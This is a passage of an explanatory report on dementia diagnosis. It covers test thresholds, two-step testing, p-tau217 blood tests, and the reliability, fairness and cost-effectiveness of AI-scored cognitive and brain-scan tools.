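If missing a case of dementia is nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the clinic should refer anyone whose chance of having it is above 10%. The threshold should be much higher for confirming Alzheimer's disease before drug treatment, because a false positive could expose someone to danger for no benefit. Lecanemab, for example, can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, and patients taking it need an infusion every two weeks and repeated MRI scans to check for these side effects.

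The same reasoning applies to blood tests for Alzheimer's disease. *Biomarker‐Based Diagnosis and Care Pathways for Alzheimer's Disease*, a consensus statement by Belgian experts, recommends a lower threshold when the test is used for screening or triage. The Alzheimer's Association, a US charity, recommends a high-sensitivity blood test for sorting patients with a measurable impairment. Its guideline requires sensitivity of at least 90% but specificity of only 75%, according to the laboratory magazine CLP. Someone who tests negative probably does not have the disease, but a positive result still needs confirming.

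Some tests use two thresholds, one for ruling the disease out and one for ruling it in. People who score in between get no answer. With BioCog, the Swedish tablet test, this happened to 18% of patients. Using two thresholds is more honest than forcing every score into one of two groups, but the clinic must then decide what to do for the people in between.

### Testing twice

A second test can remove many of the false positives. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 5% of whom have dementia, 140 test positive. If those 140 take a different test, also with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, it flags on average 40.5 of the 45 people with dementia and 9.5 of the 95 without. The PPV rises from 32% to 81%.

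Adding the second test also means that more cases are missed. The first test missed 5 of the 50 people with dementia and the second misses another 4 or 5, so the two-step path misses 9 or 10. Lowering the first test's threshold would catch some of them, but many more people would then need the second test.

This calculation assumes that the errors of the two tests are independent. In other words, a healthy person whom the first test wrongly flags is no more likely than any other healthy person to fail the second. Two memory tests in a row would probably break this assumption, because someone who is depressed, hard of hearing or had little schooling may do badly on both. If half of the 95 false positives also failed the second test, the PPV would be only 46%. (Shared errors have one small benefit. People with dementia who fail the first test would also be more likely to fail the second, so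 the path would miss fewer of them.)

The two tests should therefore measure different things. A memory test followed by a blood test for Alzheimer's proteins suits this purpose, because poor schooling can lower a person's memory score but does not cause a positive blood test.

### What the blood test detects

The leading blood test measures p-tau217, a form of the protein tau with a phosphate group attached at position 217. Researchers think amyloid in the brain leads to this change in tau, so a high level in the blood suggests that a person has Alzheimer's disease in the biological sense.

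The blood test's accuracy is good but varies. *Obstacles and solutions for implementing amyloid‐targeting treatments in Europe* (Hofmann and Perneczky, 2026) puts sensitivity and specificity at about 90%. The Belgian statement gives a similar pooled figure, but states that much of the evidence comes from selected research groups and that accuracy in ordinary practice may be lower. *Noninvasive diagnosis of Alzheimer’s disease* cites an analysis of 30 studies in which the test had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 86% when judged against amyloid PET scans. It was less accurate in people without cognitive impairment, the group a screening programme would test. Results also differ between manufacturers, and a review described in Alzheimer Europe's *Review looks at blood tests for Alzheimer’s disease diagnosis* (2025) found considerable variation between tests and laboratory platforms.

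*Plasma p-tau217 measured by the Elecsys automated immunoassay* reports how one version of the blood test performed in 303 memory clinic patients with MCI or mild dementia. The test had an AUC of 0.93 when compared with spinal fluid results. The researchers set a lower threshold with 95% sensitivity and an upper one with 95% specificity. The 27% of patients who fell between the two would still need a scan or a spinal fluid sample. The thresholds may work slightly less well on other patients because the researchers set them using this same group. In Britain, *The Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis and Plasma Phospho-Tau217 (ADAPT) study stage 1* (Keshavan, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2026) checked thresholds for two commercial tests against spinal fluid and amyloid PET.

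Hofmann and Perneczky note that spinal fluid tests and amyloid PET disagree in about 10% of cases, so a blood test could hardly agree with both much more than 90% of the time.

### A correct result that can still mislead

A positive blood test can correctly detect Alzheimer's proteins even when something else is causing the patient's symptoms. More than half of people over 80 with healthy cognition may have these proteins in the brain, according to Dementia Researcher's *Alzheimer's Blood Test Guidance* (2026). Many of them will never have symptoms from the proteins. If one of these people becomes forgetful because of small strokes or depression, the blood test will probably still be positive.

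Suppose 100 people over 80 have memory problems, and Alzheimer's disease is the cause in 60 of them. Assume that half of the other 40 also have Alzheimer's proteins, the same share as among healthy people their age. If the blood test correctly identifies 90% of people with the proteins and 90% of people without them, it would be positive in 54 of the 60. It would also be positive in 20 of the 40: 18 who have the proteins and 2 who do not. A positive result would raise the chance that Alzheimer's disease is causing the symptoms from 60% to only 73%, while a negative result would lower it to 23%. In this age group, even a very accurate blood test is more useful for ruling out Alzheimer's disease as the cause than for confirming it.

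Bhatia and Khatak (2026), in *A positive Alzheimer's blood biomarker is not a diagnosis*, propose that doctors consider in turn whether the proteins are present, whether they are the main cause of the symptoms, and whether the patient is suitable for treatment. The blood test helps mainly with the first question. To answer the second, a doctor has to compare the result with the patient's symptoms and how they have developed.

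The UK guidance of October 2026 gives similar advice. A panel of nine neurologists and four psychiatrists, convened by the Association of British Neurologists and the Royal College of Psychiatrists, made 22 recommendations. The panel prefers p-tau217 to the other blood markers, but only as part of a full specialist assessment, when a doctor already suspects Alzheimer's disease and the patient has done poorly on cognitive tests. People who worry about their memory but score normally on cognitive tests should not have the blood test, and neither should people without symptoms, except in research.

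The panel had good reasons to act before the evidence was complete. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and tests, has recommended spinal fluid tests for confirming Alzheimer's disease since 2018, yet fewer than 5% of NHS dementia services have been able to offer them. Diagnoses based on a clinical assessment and an ordinary brain scan match the findings at autopsy only about 70% of the time. Private companies already sell blood tests directly to the public. Researchers are still investigating, in ADAPT and a second study, READ-OUT, how well the tests work in the NHS and whether they are worth the cost.

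Demand is also growing in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared four blood tests for people with cognitive problems. Psychiatric News' *FDA Clears Two New Blood Tests to Detect Alzheimer’s in Adults* (2026) reported that it cleared two in August 2026, including one for adults as young as 40. Alzheimer's disease is rare at 40, so false positives are a greater concern at that age. Hofmann and Perneczky say some results in young patients may need to be confirmed with a scan or spinal fluid test. National Geographic's *What Alzheimer’s Blood Tests Can’t Tell You About Your Dementia Risk* (2026) reported that more people without memory problems are seeking the tests, although doctors are still working out what the results mean for such people. A study described in Mass General Brigham's *Blood Test Predicts Alzheimer’s Disease Risk* (2026) suggests that p-tau217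 may help predict later impairment, but a higher risk is not a diagnosis.

### Whether blood tests replace AI tests

Blood tests are likely to displace some AI tests. AI tests that use speech, retinal images or scans of the brain's sugar use to guess whether someone has amyloid now compete with a simple blood test. In the review of sugar-use scans described earlier, the median AUC for this task was 0.83, compared with 0.93 for the blood test in the memory clinic study. The two figures come from different patients, but an indirect test would need to be much cheaper or more convenient than a blood test to be worth using.

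AI tests that measure impairment have a clearer role, because the blood test cannot measure it. The UK guidance requires evidence of impairment before a blood test, and Hofmann and Perneczky see digital cognitive tests as a way to cope with Europe's shortage of staff who can collect that evidence. Altuna would also use digital tests partway through a staged assessment. The doctor would start with the patient's or family's concern and a brief cognitive test, then ask about daily life and mood. Digital measurements could add detail before the doctor decides who needs a biological test. In the two-step example above, the first test reduced the number of people who needed the second from 1,000 to 140.

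A tablet test used this way must detect impairment well, but it doesn't have to identify the cause. This narrower role suits BioCog and similar tests better than the broader roles some developers claim. Tools that recognise other types of dementia are still useful, because a negative p-tau217 result makes Alzheimer's disease less likely but doesn't show what the patient has instead.

### Harms of wrong results and early labels

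Researchers know little about what happens to people after a wrong result. The best evidence on screening comes from IU-CHOICE, a US trial that randomly assigned 4,005 people to have cognitive screening or not. The two groups had similar levels of depression and anxiety after one, six and twelve months.

This is mildly reassuring, but the trial cannot show that false positives are harmless. It compared whole groups, and most people who are screened get a negative result, so distress among the few with a false positive could have little effect on the average. Of those who screened positive, 66% refused further assessment and may never have learned whether the result was right. Also, 38% of the people the researchers assessed for the trial refused to take part, and they may have included those most afraid of a diagnosis.

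The USPSTF cites some studies that linked knowing one's diagnosis to more stress and depression and a lower quality of life, and others that found no such link. Even a correct early diagnosis can be temporary. In one review, 32% of people with MCI developed dementia within five years, but in other studies between 10% and 40% returned to normal cognition over about four to five years. Some people therefore spend years expecting a decline that does not happen. Hazan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Positive Alzheimer Disease Blood-Based Biomarker Result Mean*, add that doctors have limited data on when to give people with MCI a blood test and how to counsel them about it.

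False reassurance has received even less study, but we can calculate how often it is likely to happen. When 5% of people have dementia, a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity gives a normal result to 860 of every 1,000 people, of whom 5, or about one in 170, have dementia. At a clinic where half the patients have dementia, it gives a normal result to 500 of every 1,000, of whom 50, or one in ten, have dementia. A normal result is therefore least reliable for people who already have the most reason to suspect dementia. If a patient's daughter has noticed a clear change, a GP who sends the patient home because a tablet-based test was normal would be making a serious mistake.

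### The case for finding dementia early

An early diagnosis can help because a doctor may find a treatable cause, such as a thyroid problem or the side effects of a medicine. Patients can also decide, while they are still able to, who will manage their money and what care they want. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recognises these benefits but says that no trial has clearly shown that screening produces them. The IU-CHOICE trial found no difference between screened and unscreened patients in quality of life, use of health care or planning for future care, although 42% of the quality-of-life data were missing at twelve months.

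Drugs for early Alzheimer's disease have strengthened the case for early diagnosis, since people diagnosed late are not eligible for them. Hofmann and Perneczky say lecanemab and donanemab delay progression by about six months over 18 months of treatment. They argue that stressing a patient's "right not to know" holds up progress and, as a general policy, is unethical because it delays treatment for those who might benefit most.

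Hofmann and Perneczky's argument depends on the drugs being worth having, which several European authorities doubt. In December 2025, Germany's decision-making body concluded that lecanemab had no additional benefit over existing treatment. France refused to pay for early access, and NICE did not recommend the drug for routine NHS use over concerns about its cost-effectiveness. Even Hofmann and Perneczky expect only a small portion of patients with early symptoms to be eligible.

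Better drugs may follow. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports interim results for diranersen, which targets tau and needs only two injections a year. After 96 weeks, people on one dose level had declined 38% less than those first given a placebo. The difference was 1.09 points on an 18-point scale, which implies a decline of about 1.8 points instead of 2.9. The trial was mid-stage, and a larger one would have to confirm the result.

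All these drugs are for people who already have symptoms. The case for screening healthy people would be much stronger if they could be treated before symptoms appeared. TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, a trial of such early treatment, was still under way in September 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026).

### Whether to screen everyone

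The USPSTF still holds, as it decided in 2014 and again in 2020, that it has too little evidence to recommend for or against screening people aged 65 or over who have no recognised symptoms. In June 2025 it published a research plan for an update, *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults*, but progress has been slow. The panel met in November 2026 for the first time since March 2025, with eight new members. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), an account of the meeting by the research organisation AcademyHealth, does not list dementia among the topics. A recommendation in favour of screening would matter a great deal to test makers, because most US insurers have to cover services with the panel's top two grades at no cost to the patient.

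The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises the UK's governments, went further in November 2025 and recommended against a population screening programme. Its *Evidence Map on Population Screening for Dementia* (2025) summarises the research behind this decision. An earlier review had found that most positive results among people under 85 would be wrong, much as in the MMSE table above. The new search found 45 further studies of tests and 51 of treatments, but none of the treatment studies involved people whose MCI had been found by a screening programme. The committee's minutes record considerable concern that screening would do more harm than good while treatment is so limited.

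The two positions differ less than their wording suggests. Neither body found good evidence that screening improves people's lives, and neither advises doctors to ignore symptoms. The Alzheimer's Society and Alzheimer's Research UK, two charities with good reason to want earlier diagnosis, supported the UK decision but asked for a brief review every year instead of waiting three years.

More accurate AI tests would answer only part of the committees' objection. Two-step testing could already raise the PPV to about 81% if the errors were independent, but finding 40 of 50 people with dementia helps them only if something useful follows. A trial that screened people with an AI test and then measured their health, planning and distress would do more to change the committees' decisions than another small gain in AUC.

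Screening a group at much higher risk is easier to justify. The Down's Syndrome Association told the UK NSC that dementia affects 9% of people with Down's syndrome in their forties and 32% of those in their fifties. A single test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of 47% in the younger group and 81% in the older one. A suitable test is hard to find because the MMSE does not work for people with a learning disability, and an AI model trained on other people's scores may not work for them either. The committee has invited proposals for screening such groups.

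## Whether automated scoring is objective and fair

A test can work for most people and still fail a particular group, as the MMSE does with people who have a learning disability. Developers nevertheless present automated scoring as objective, with some justification. Software will normally give the same recording the same score every time, in any clinic, whereas two doctors can mark the same drawing differently.

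### How much human raters disagree

Marking errors are common even in drug trials, which train their examiners. *Identifying and Addressing Common Rater Errors in MMSE Administration and Scoring* (Machizawa, Barbati and colleagues, 2025) covers 10,203 assessments from two international Alzheimer's trials. Reviewers flagged scoring errors in 27.0% and mistakes in giving the test in 26.8%. Ordinary clinics may do worse. *Improving Accuracy of ACE-III Marking* (Moltu, Tun and colleagues, 2025) examines 45 longer cognitive tests from an English mental health team, of which only 20 had no marking errors. Errors were most common in marking copied cubes and clock drawings.

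Many of these errors are small. In *Self-administered gerocognitive examination (SAGE) aids early detection of cognitive impairment*, primary care staff gave the wrong total 78% of the time, but two thirds of their totals were within two points of the researchers'. On average, they scored patients 1.45 points too high, which makes patients look healthier than they are.

Some raters are stricter than others. Two raters marked the clocks of 547 people for *Digital Clock and Recall* and agreed on 89.5% of clocks drawn from memory, but one passed about 76% of the clocks and the other 68%. Software with a fixed rule would remove that difference, even if the rule were a poor one.

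Researchers often measure agreement on brain scans with the intraclass correlation (ICC). This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between patients rather than between raters, so 1 means perfect agreement. The two radiologists in Milan whom Calloni and colleagues compared with Quantib ND had ICCs from 0.59 to 0.86, depending on the scale and the part of the brain. Three raters in *Towards validation in clinical routine* agreed somewhat more closely, with ICCs from 0.71 to 0.91.

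Radiologists who rate brain atrophy on a common scale agree fairly well, but ordinary written reports are less consistent with scale ratings. *Radiological Reporting of Brain Atrophy in MRI* found a kappa of only 0.21–0.30 between the reports and the ratings, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Software would probably help most in hospitals that still rely on free text, although a rating scale would also help them.

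### Repeatable and correct

An automated score can be repeatable, meaning it comes out the same each time, without being valid, meaning it measures the right thing. A program that gave everybody a score of 0.6 would be perfectly repeatable but useless for detecting dementia. It is also much easier to get the same score twice from one recording than from testing one person twice, because people have good and bad days.

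Van der Landen, Sikkes and colleagues (2025), in *Test‐retest reliability and feasibility of web‐based cognitive assessment cCOG*, asked people at risk of dementia to take an online test at home twice, a month apart. Among the 226 with both scores, the ICC was 0.75, with similar results across age, sex, education and type of device. This is good by the usual standards, but it leaves a lot of noise in one person's result. Scores run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so the largest difference to expect from chance alone, 95% of the time, is about:

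1.96 × √2 × 0.15 × √(1 − 0.75) = 0.21

A woman who scores 0.80 in May and 0.65 in June may not have declined at all.

The Mayo Clinic's online test did about as well. *Reliability of the remote digital self‐administered Stricker Learning Span* (Hughes, Frank and colleagues, 2025) reports an ICC of 0.78 in 1,293 people and describes this as similar to conventional in-person tests. Automatic scoring removes examiners' marking errors, but a bad night's sleep can still affect a patient's score.

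BrainCheck, another computerised test, shows why repeatability is not enough. *Validation of BrainCheck Digital Cognitive Assessments* (Huynh, Mirshahi and colleagues, 2025) reports ICCs of 0.69–0.89 when 60 people repeated BrainCheck's tasks. But the tasks' correlations with the matching paper tests were only 0.31–0.57, and even at 0.57, one test accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. The tasks may do better among patients, because everyone in the study reported being healthy and correlations tend to be lower when people differ little. The paper tests are also imperfect. Still, these figures only weakly support the conclusion, by a team mostly from BrainCheck, that its tasks are comparable to the paper tests.

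### One brain, several volumes

Different programs can also give different measurements for the same scan. *Comparative Analysis of Four Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Software for Brain Volumetry* (Saltarelli, Di Cerbo and colleagues, 2026) compared four products on identical MRI scans of 47 patients with tremor. The average combined volume of the two hippocampi was 7.2 millilitres with mdbrain and 9.3 millilitres with icobrain dm, a 29% increase. The true volumes were unknown, so the study cannot show which product came closer to them.

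A constant difference would do little harm if each company compared patients with healthy people measured by its own program. But the ICC for the hippocampus was only 0.49, and the type of ICC used ignores constant differences. The programs therefore also disagreed, to some extent, about which patients had small hippocampi.

Programs disagree more about whether a brain region is abnormal than about its volume. Aresta and colleagues compared two programs, TRACE4AD and Quantib ND. The programs' measurements of hippocampal volume had a correlation of 0.88, but the kappa (agreement beyond chance) for whether the hippocampus had shrunk was 0.47, and 0.30 for the right side alone. Their measurements of parietal lobe volume had a correlation of 0.92, but they agreed no better than chance on whether the lobe was abnormal.

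Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be low even when two programs agree on most scans, if few scans are abnormal. If each program calls 10% of scans abnormal, they will agree on 82% by chance, so agreement on 90% gives a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The disagreements still matter because they fall on patients near the cut-off, for whom the software was supposed to decide whether the scan was abnormal.

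Changing programs between two scans is even riskier. In *Automated hippocampal volume measurement*, the results of two programs differed by at least 7.9% on average. People with Alzheimer's disease lose about 4.4% of their hippocampal volume a year, so switching programs could hide almost two years of shrinkage or show that much when none had occurred.

The scanner can also add error to measurements of brain volume. Buchert, Suppa and colleagues (2025), in *Easy-to-use and easy-to-interpret quality control*, studied 446 scans of one healthy man, taken on 96 scanners at 76 sites. Each session produced several scans in a row, so any change in the measured volume of his hippocampi within a session was error. About 22% of the scanner settings gave volumes that were unstable by the researchers' definition. Choosing settings by image contrast and the width of the scanned area cut this to 12%, but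 also rejected 15% of the stable ones.

Gebest, Weiß and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal automated brain volumetry versus expert visual assessment of atrophy progression*, describe a more alarming case. Two neuroradiologists saw no change between two scans of a patient with MCI, taken on the same machine within 11 months. Siemens's software reported implausible growth of 27.8% in the right hippocampus and 21.7% in the left. The hospital's scans did not fully follow the protocol the software requires, which may explain the error, but other busy hospitals could easily make the same mistake.

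### The choices behind a score

Before any software scores a patient, people also decide which diagnoses it should learn from (some of which are wrong), which healthy people to compare patients with, where to put the cut-off and what counts as impairment. Even amyloid scans need someone to interpret them. In *Interrater agreement and variability in visual reading of [18F] flutemetamol PET images*, three experts disagreed on 25 of 192 scans (13%).

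Piot, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of reference curves for brain atrophy and analysis of robustness*, tested how much the comparison group affects the results. They drew curves of normal brain volume from scans of 3,730 healthy people, taken on MRI scanners with weaker and stronger magnets. With the research program FastSurfer, 7% to 24% of healthy people were classed as having shrunken hippocampi, depending on the curve. With another program, AssemblyNet, the range was narrower, at 9% to 13%.

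A cut-off can mislead in the same way. Clinicians commonly treat a score below 26 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment as a sign of impairment, but the South African workplace sample in *Montreal Cognitive Assessment test* averaged 25.5. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about half of these people would count as impaired. Of the 18 who could not name a drawing of a camel, 12 could describe the animal, for example by saying it lives in the desert, but still got no point for that item. Software would apply this scoring rule more consistently than a person would, without making it fairer.

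### Healthy people who speak more than one language

The clearest evidence of unfair scoring comes from a study of CognoMemory, the University of Sheffield's speech test. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) compared 202 healthy multilingual people with 219 healthy people who spoke only English. The multilingual group was recruited through four community centres in Sheffield and Bradford, and also spoke Somali, Chinese (Mandarin or Cantonese), or a language from a group the researchers call South Asian, which included Urdu, Punjabi and Arabic. They answered 14 questions in English from an on-screen character.

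The models were trained on data from 974 other people who spoke only English, 206 of whom had dementia or mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Everyone in the test groups was healthy, so any result of MCI or dementia was a false positive.

| Healthy group | People | Average age | Wrongly flagged | Flagged as dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, younger | 163 | 48 | 12% | 4% |
| English only, older | 56 | 83 | 16% | 5% |
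| Somali | 54 | 41 | 37% | 12% |
| Chinese | 47 | 56 | 28% | 10% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 51 | 54 | 31% | 7% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 50 | 52 | 35% | 25% |

Overall, the models wrongly flagged 33.2% of the multilingual speakers, 2.5 times the rate for the others (13.2%). Age cannot explain this, because the models flagged only 16% of English speakers in their eighties. The true gap may be even larger, because before testing each multilingual group, the researchers added four fifths of that group to the training set, all labelled healthy, which should have made the models less likely to flag such speakers.

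The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in the speech recognisers' error rates. Models that used only the sound of the voice showed no significant gap either. A gap did appear in models that used the words, mainly in questions about recent news and school, in the fluency tasks and in reading aloud.

Pahar and colleagues suggest that cultural references are part of the cause. In answers about news and school, place names were prominent among people with dementia, while healthy people also named British prime ministers. South Asian speakers often mentioned Pakistan or Lahore. A model that linked place names with dementia could therefore misclassify a healthy person who talks about growing up in Lahore.

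This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The team compared which words were distinctive in each group but did not test whether removing the place names reduced false positives. Place names also cannot explain the gap in the reading task, where people read a set text, though small differences in pronunciation or transcription may matter there. Some multilingual participants also recorded themselves in community centres, where helpers' voices could have been included in the transcript.

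The results also held with a different training set. When the team trained models on the Pitt recordings and tested them on picture descriptions, the models wrongly flagged 42% of multilingual speakers and 30% of other speakers.

Nobody knows how well the test detects dementia in multilingual people. The study included none with a cognitive impairment, because they did not have enough English to complete the test. With a higher cut-off for multilingual speakers, only 13% of the healthy ones tested positive, but the team could not measure how many people with dementia the new cut-off would miss.

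### Scans, sex and ethnicity

Scan models can be unfair too, though the main problem in the largest recent study was failing to detect dementia. *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification* (Ho, Charisis and colleagues, 2026) analysed MRI measurements from 9,007 people in American research studies. For a fair comparison, it used 284 people from each of three groups (non-Hispanic White, African American and Hispanic White), half of them with Alzheimer's dementia, and matched the groups for age and sex.

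A model trained on equal numbers of White, African American and Hispanic people still missed dementia at different rates. It missed about 12% of White people with dementia, 30% of African Americans and 26% of Hispanic people.

The cause is uncertain. The team did not match the groups for schooling or income, and Hispanic people with dementia in the main dataset averaged 11.8 years of education, compared with 15.7 for White people. Doctors may also have mistaken other conditions for Alzheimer's disease more often in some groups, so some of the people the model seemed to miss may not have had it.

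Earlier results are mixed. An Alzheimer's model in *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training* showed no significant difference by race but was more accurate for women than for men. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* also reported a higher balanced accuracy in women (88%) than in men (79%), although the researchers had balanced the data by sex.

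Many datasets are too narrow to reveal such gaps. The people who took the Mayo Clinic's online test were 97% White and averaged nearly 16 years of education. In *PROCESS-2*, Pahar and colleagues list 14 datasets for research on speech and cognitive decline, which together cover only English, Chinese, Greek and Japanese. There is even less evidence on income, though poor internet connections made it hard for some people in the multilingual study to finish.

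### What the remedies can do

Recruiting more varied participants is necessary, but Ho and colleagues' results suggest that it is not enough. Ho and colleagues also tried a training method called RegAlign, which uses a small number of diagnosed people from the underrepresented group and trains the model to give similar scores to people with the same diagnosis in both groups. It cut missed cases from 30% to 15% among African Americans and from 26% to 11% among Hispanic people, without making the model worse for White people. Some versions had drawbacks. For example, when the team started from a model trained only on Hispanic people, false positives in that group rose from 15% to 18%.

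Corrections for bias can also overshoot. In *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026) divided how often their models gave a particular result to one sex by how often they gave it to the other. A ratio of 1 means both sexes received that result equally often. Their correction moved the ratio from 1.167 to 0.823, which is slightly further from 1 in the opposite direction, although they describe the change as a reduction in disparity.

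Reporting accuracy by group would at least expose these problems, if the groups are large enough. The models flagged 20 of the 54 Somali speakers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 51%. This sample is large enough to show a problem, but too small to show that Somali speakers fare worse than Chinese speakers.

Developers also have to decide which measure of accuracy should be equal across groups. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and specificity in two groups, and dementia affects 10% of one and 20% of the other. The error rates are equal, but a positive result is correct 50% of the time in the first group and 69% in the second. Making those percentages equal would require unequal error rates.

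Local norms, which compare patients with healthy people from a similar background, would help with cases like the South African one. For scans, *Quantitative MRI in Neuroimaging* notes that no universally accepted reference data exist across ethnic groups and ages, and advises clinics to check software themselves before using it. But norms only change the cut-off, so they cannot fix a model that treats the name of someone's home town as evidence of dementia.

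Norms are most controversial when they depend on race or ethnicity. Suppose healthy people average 27 points in one group and 25 in another, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. A cut-off 1.5 standard deviations below each average would be 24 in the first group and 22 in the second. A man in the second group who scores 23 would pass, but he would fail if the first group's cut-off were used.

Critics object that using a lower cut-off for a racial group with lower average scores can hide real disease. If the group scores lower because years of untreated high blood pressure have damaged its members' brains, the lower cut-off leaves people who need a diagnosis without one. They also object that this approach treats race as a biological fact about the brain, when it may only stand in for poverty or bad schools.

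A single cut-off is not neutral either. If one group scores lower because its members take the test in their second language, the cut-off labels healthy people as impaired. Ho and colleagues cite cancer-prediction models that ignored ethnicity and gave more false positives for Hispanic and Asian patients. They treat race and ethnicity as social categories, not as stand-ins for biology.

Adjusting for first language or years of schooling is easier to defend, because these affect test performance directly. But people with less schooling also have a higher risk of dementia, so a full adjustment for schooling could remove some of the real difference in risk. Researchers could settle much of this by following people in the second group who score 22 or 23. If they lose their independence as often as people in the first group with the same scores, the lower cut-off is missing cases of disease.

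## Whether the tests save money or improve care

Even an accurate and fair test costs money, and it helps patients only if someone acts on the result. Articles about AI tests often call them cost-effective without giving any costs. *Reimagining dementia screening* (Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang, 2025), which is based on more than 180 interviews, calls speech analysis cost-effective but gives no figures for its costs or savings.

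### The cost of finding one case

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 people, 5% of whom have dementia, a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity gave 140 positive results, 45 of them correct. Suppose the test costs £10 and a full assessment costs £500. The health service spends £10,000 on tests and £70,000 on assessments, which comes to £80,000, or about £1,780 for each case found, assuming every assessment is correct. More than half of the money, £47,500, is spent assessing the 95 people who tested positive but don't have dementia.

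| Change to the example | Total cost | Cases found | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £80,000 | 45 | £1,780 |
| The test is free | £70,000 | 45 | £1,560 |
| Specificity is 95% | £56,250 | 45 | £1,250 |
| Two thirds of those who test positive refuse assessment | £33,300 | 15 | £2,220 |
| Half of the 1,000 people have dementia | £260,000 | 450 | £580 |

Raising specificity by five points saves more than twice as much as making the test free. The refusal rate also matters, and the one in the table is close to the rate in the IU-CHOICE screening trial.

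The cost per case can still make a test look like better value than it is, because doctors would have found some of these people anyway. If they would have found 20 of the 45, the £80,000 buys only 25 extra diagnoses, at £3,200 each. That figure is lower if the £80,000 is reduced by what the service would have spent on finding the 20 without the test.

The £10 price also excludes the staff time needed to explain the test and read the result. At £3.60 a minute, a published estimate for British GPs, three minutes of a GP's time costs more than the test. The service also has to pay to connect the software to its patient records, repeat unclear or abandoned tests, and follow up false positives. People who are diagnosed then need medicines, check-ups and support, which are the purpose of testing but still have to be funded.

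### A modelled saving of £123

The most detailed economic model of an AI-scored cognitive test is of the Integrated Cognitive Assessment (ICA), a short tablet test. *Health economic analysis of the integrated cognitive assessment tool* (Shore, Kalafatis and colleagues, 2023) compared the ICA with the mix of paper tests that British GPs use. Some of the researchers worked for Cognetivity, the company that makes the ICA.

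The model has two parts. The first calculates how many people would be referred to a memory clinic after each test and how many would receive a diagnosis. The second follows everyone year by year until death, as they stay healthy, develop MCI, or move through mild, moderate and severe dementia, with or without a diagnosis. This part adds up the cost of their health and social care and their quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year at half of full health counts as 0.5.

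Shore and colleagues estimated that the ICA would save £123 per person tested over a lifetime and add 0.0016 QALYs, equivalent to about 14 hours in full health. They estimated a 72% chance that the ICA is cost-effective if the NHS will pay £20,000 per QALY.

Up to the point of diagnosis, the ICA costs the NHS about £16 more per person than the paper tests, or about £1,390 for each extra diagnosis, so the saving does not come from cheaper diagnosis. The £16 figure comes from dividing the published totals by the roughly 300,800 people in the model. With staff time and laboratory tests included, the £10 ICA costs £31.67 per person, compared with £36.72 for the paper tests, mainly because a nurse does most of the work instead of a GP. But the ICA also leads to more memory clinic referrals, which add to the cost.

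Cheaper dementia care then recovers about £139 per person in the model, because Shore and colleagues assumed that diagnosis slows the disease. They assumed that 26% of people with undiagnosed mild dementia progress to moderate dementia each year, compared with 16% of those with a diagnosis. They took these rates from an earlier model of donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, and applied them to dementia in general. They acknowledge that the result could reverse without this difference in progression. Changing the assumed death rate of people with undiagnosed dementia could also reverse it.

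The accuracy figures favour the ICA too. Shore and colleagues gave it a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 80% for dementia, based on a study of people whom GPs had referred to memory clinics. Their figures for the paper tests came from studies of other patients and average 73% and 84% when weighted by how often GPs use each test. They used a sensitivity of 59% for the MMSE, whereas the US Preventive Services Task Force's pooled estimate was 89%. Using the higher figure would raise the paper tests' average sensitivity to about 81% and cut the ICA's lead from 20 percentage points to 12. A GP who already uses the Montreal Cognitive Assessment would gain very little accuracy by switching, since that test has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 81% in the model.

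Shore and colleagues also modelled the ICA as a first test in memory clinics and estimated a larger saving of £226 per person. This estimate is harder to accept. In the published inputs for memory clinics, the ICA and the paper tests are almost equally accurate for dementia, and it is hard to see from those inputs why the ICA would lead to 4% more diagnoses.

The model leaves out tablets, staff training, any monitoring of people with MCI, and unpaid care by families. Shore and colleagues expect that including unpaid care would favour the ICA. Perhaps most importantly, the model leaves out waiting time. In primary care, the ICA would increase referrals by about 5%, and in the model memory clinics see these patients without delay.

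### Other economic models

*Systematic review of health economic models* (Kwon, 2025) examined 32 economic studies of dementia assessment and diagnosis and found that ignoring limits on clinic capacity was a common weakness. Eleven of the studies concerned brain imaging, including amyloid PET, and ten concerned early assessment or diagnosis.

One American model focuses on specialist capacity, although it estimates waits instead of costs and adds a blood test, not an AI test. *Projected effect of a high performing blood test on wait times* (2026) starts from a shortage of about 630,000 specialist appointments. It projects that patients would wait 23 months for a specialist in 2027 if doctors used only a brief cognitive test to decide whom to refer, and 15 months if people who did poorly on that test also had a blood test before referral. A more specific digital test could shorten waits in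 the same way, by reducing unnecessary referrals. The projections depend on how many specialists take part.

The value of predicting decline is even less certain, because it depends on what a doctor can do with the prediction. *Evaluating dementia risk prediction in mild cognitive impairment*, by Vermeulen, Olde Rikkert and colleagues, therefore models how AI-Mind, a tool that estimates whether someone with MCI will develop dementia, compares with current practice. The scenarios vary the tool's sensitivity and specificity, how far ahead it predicts, and whether a treatment is available.

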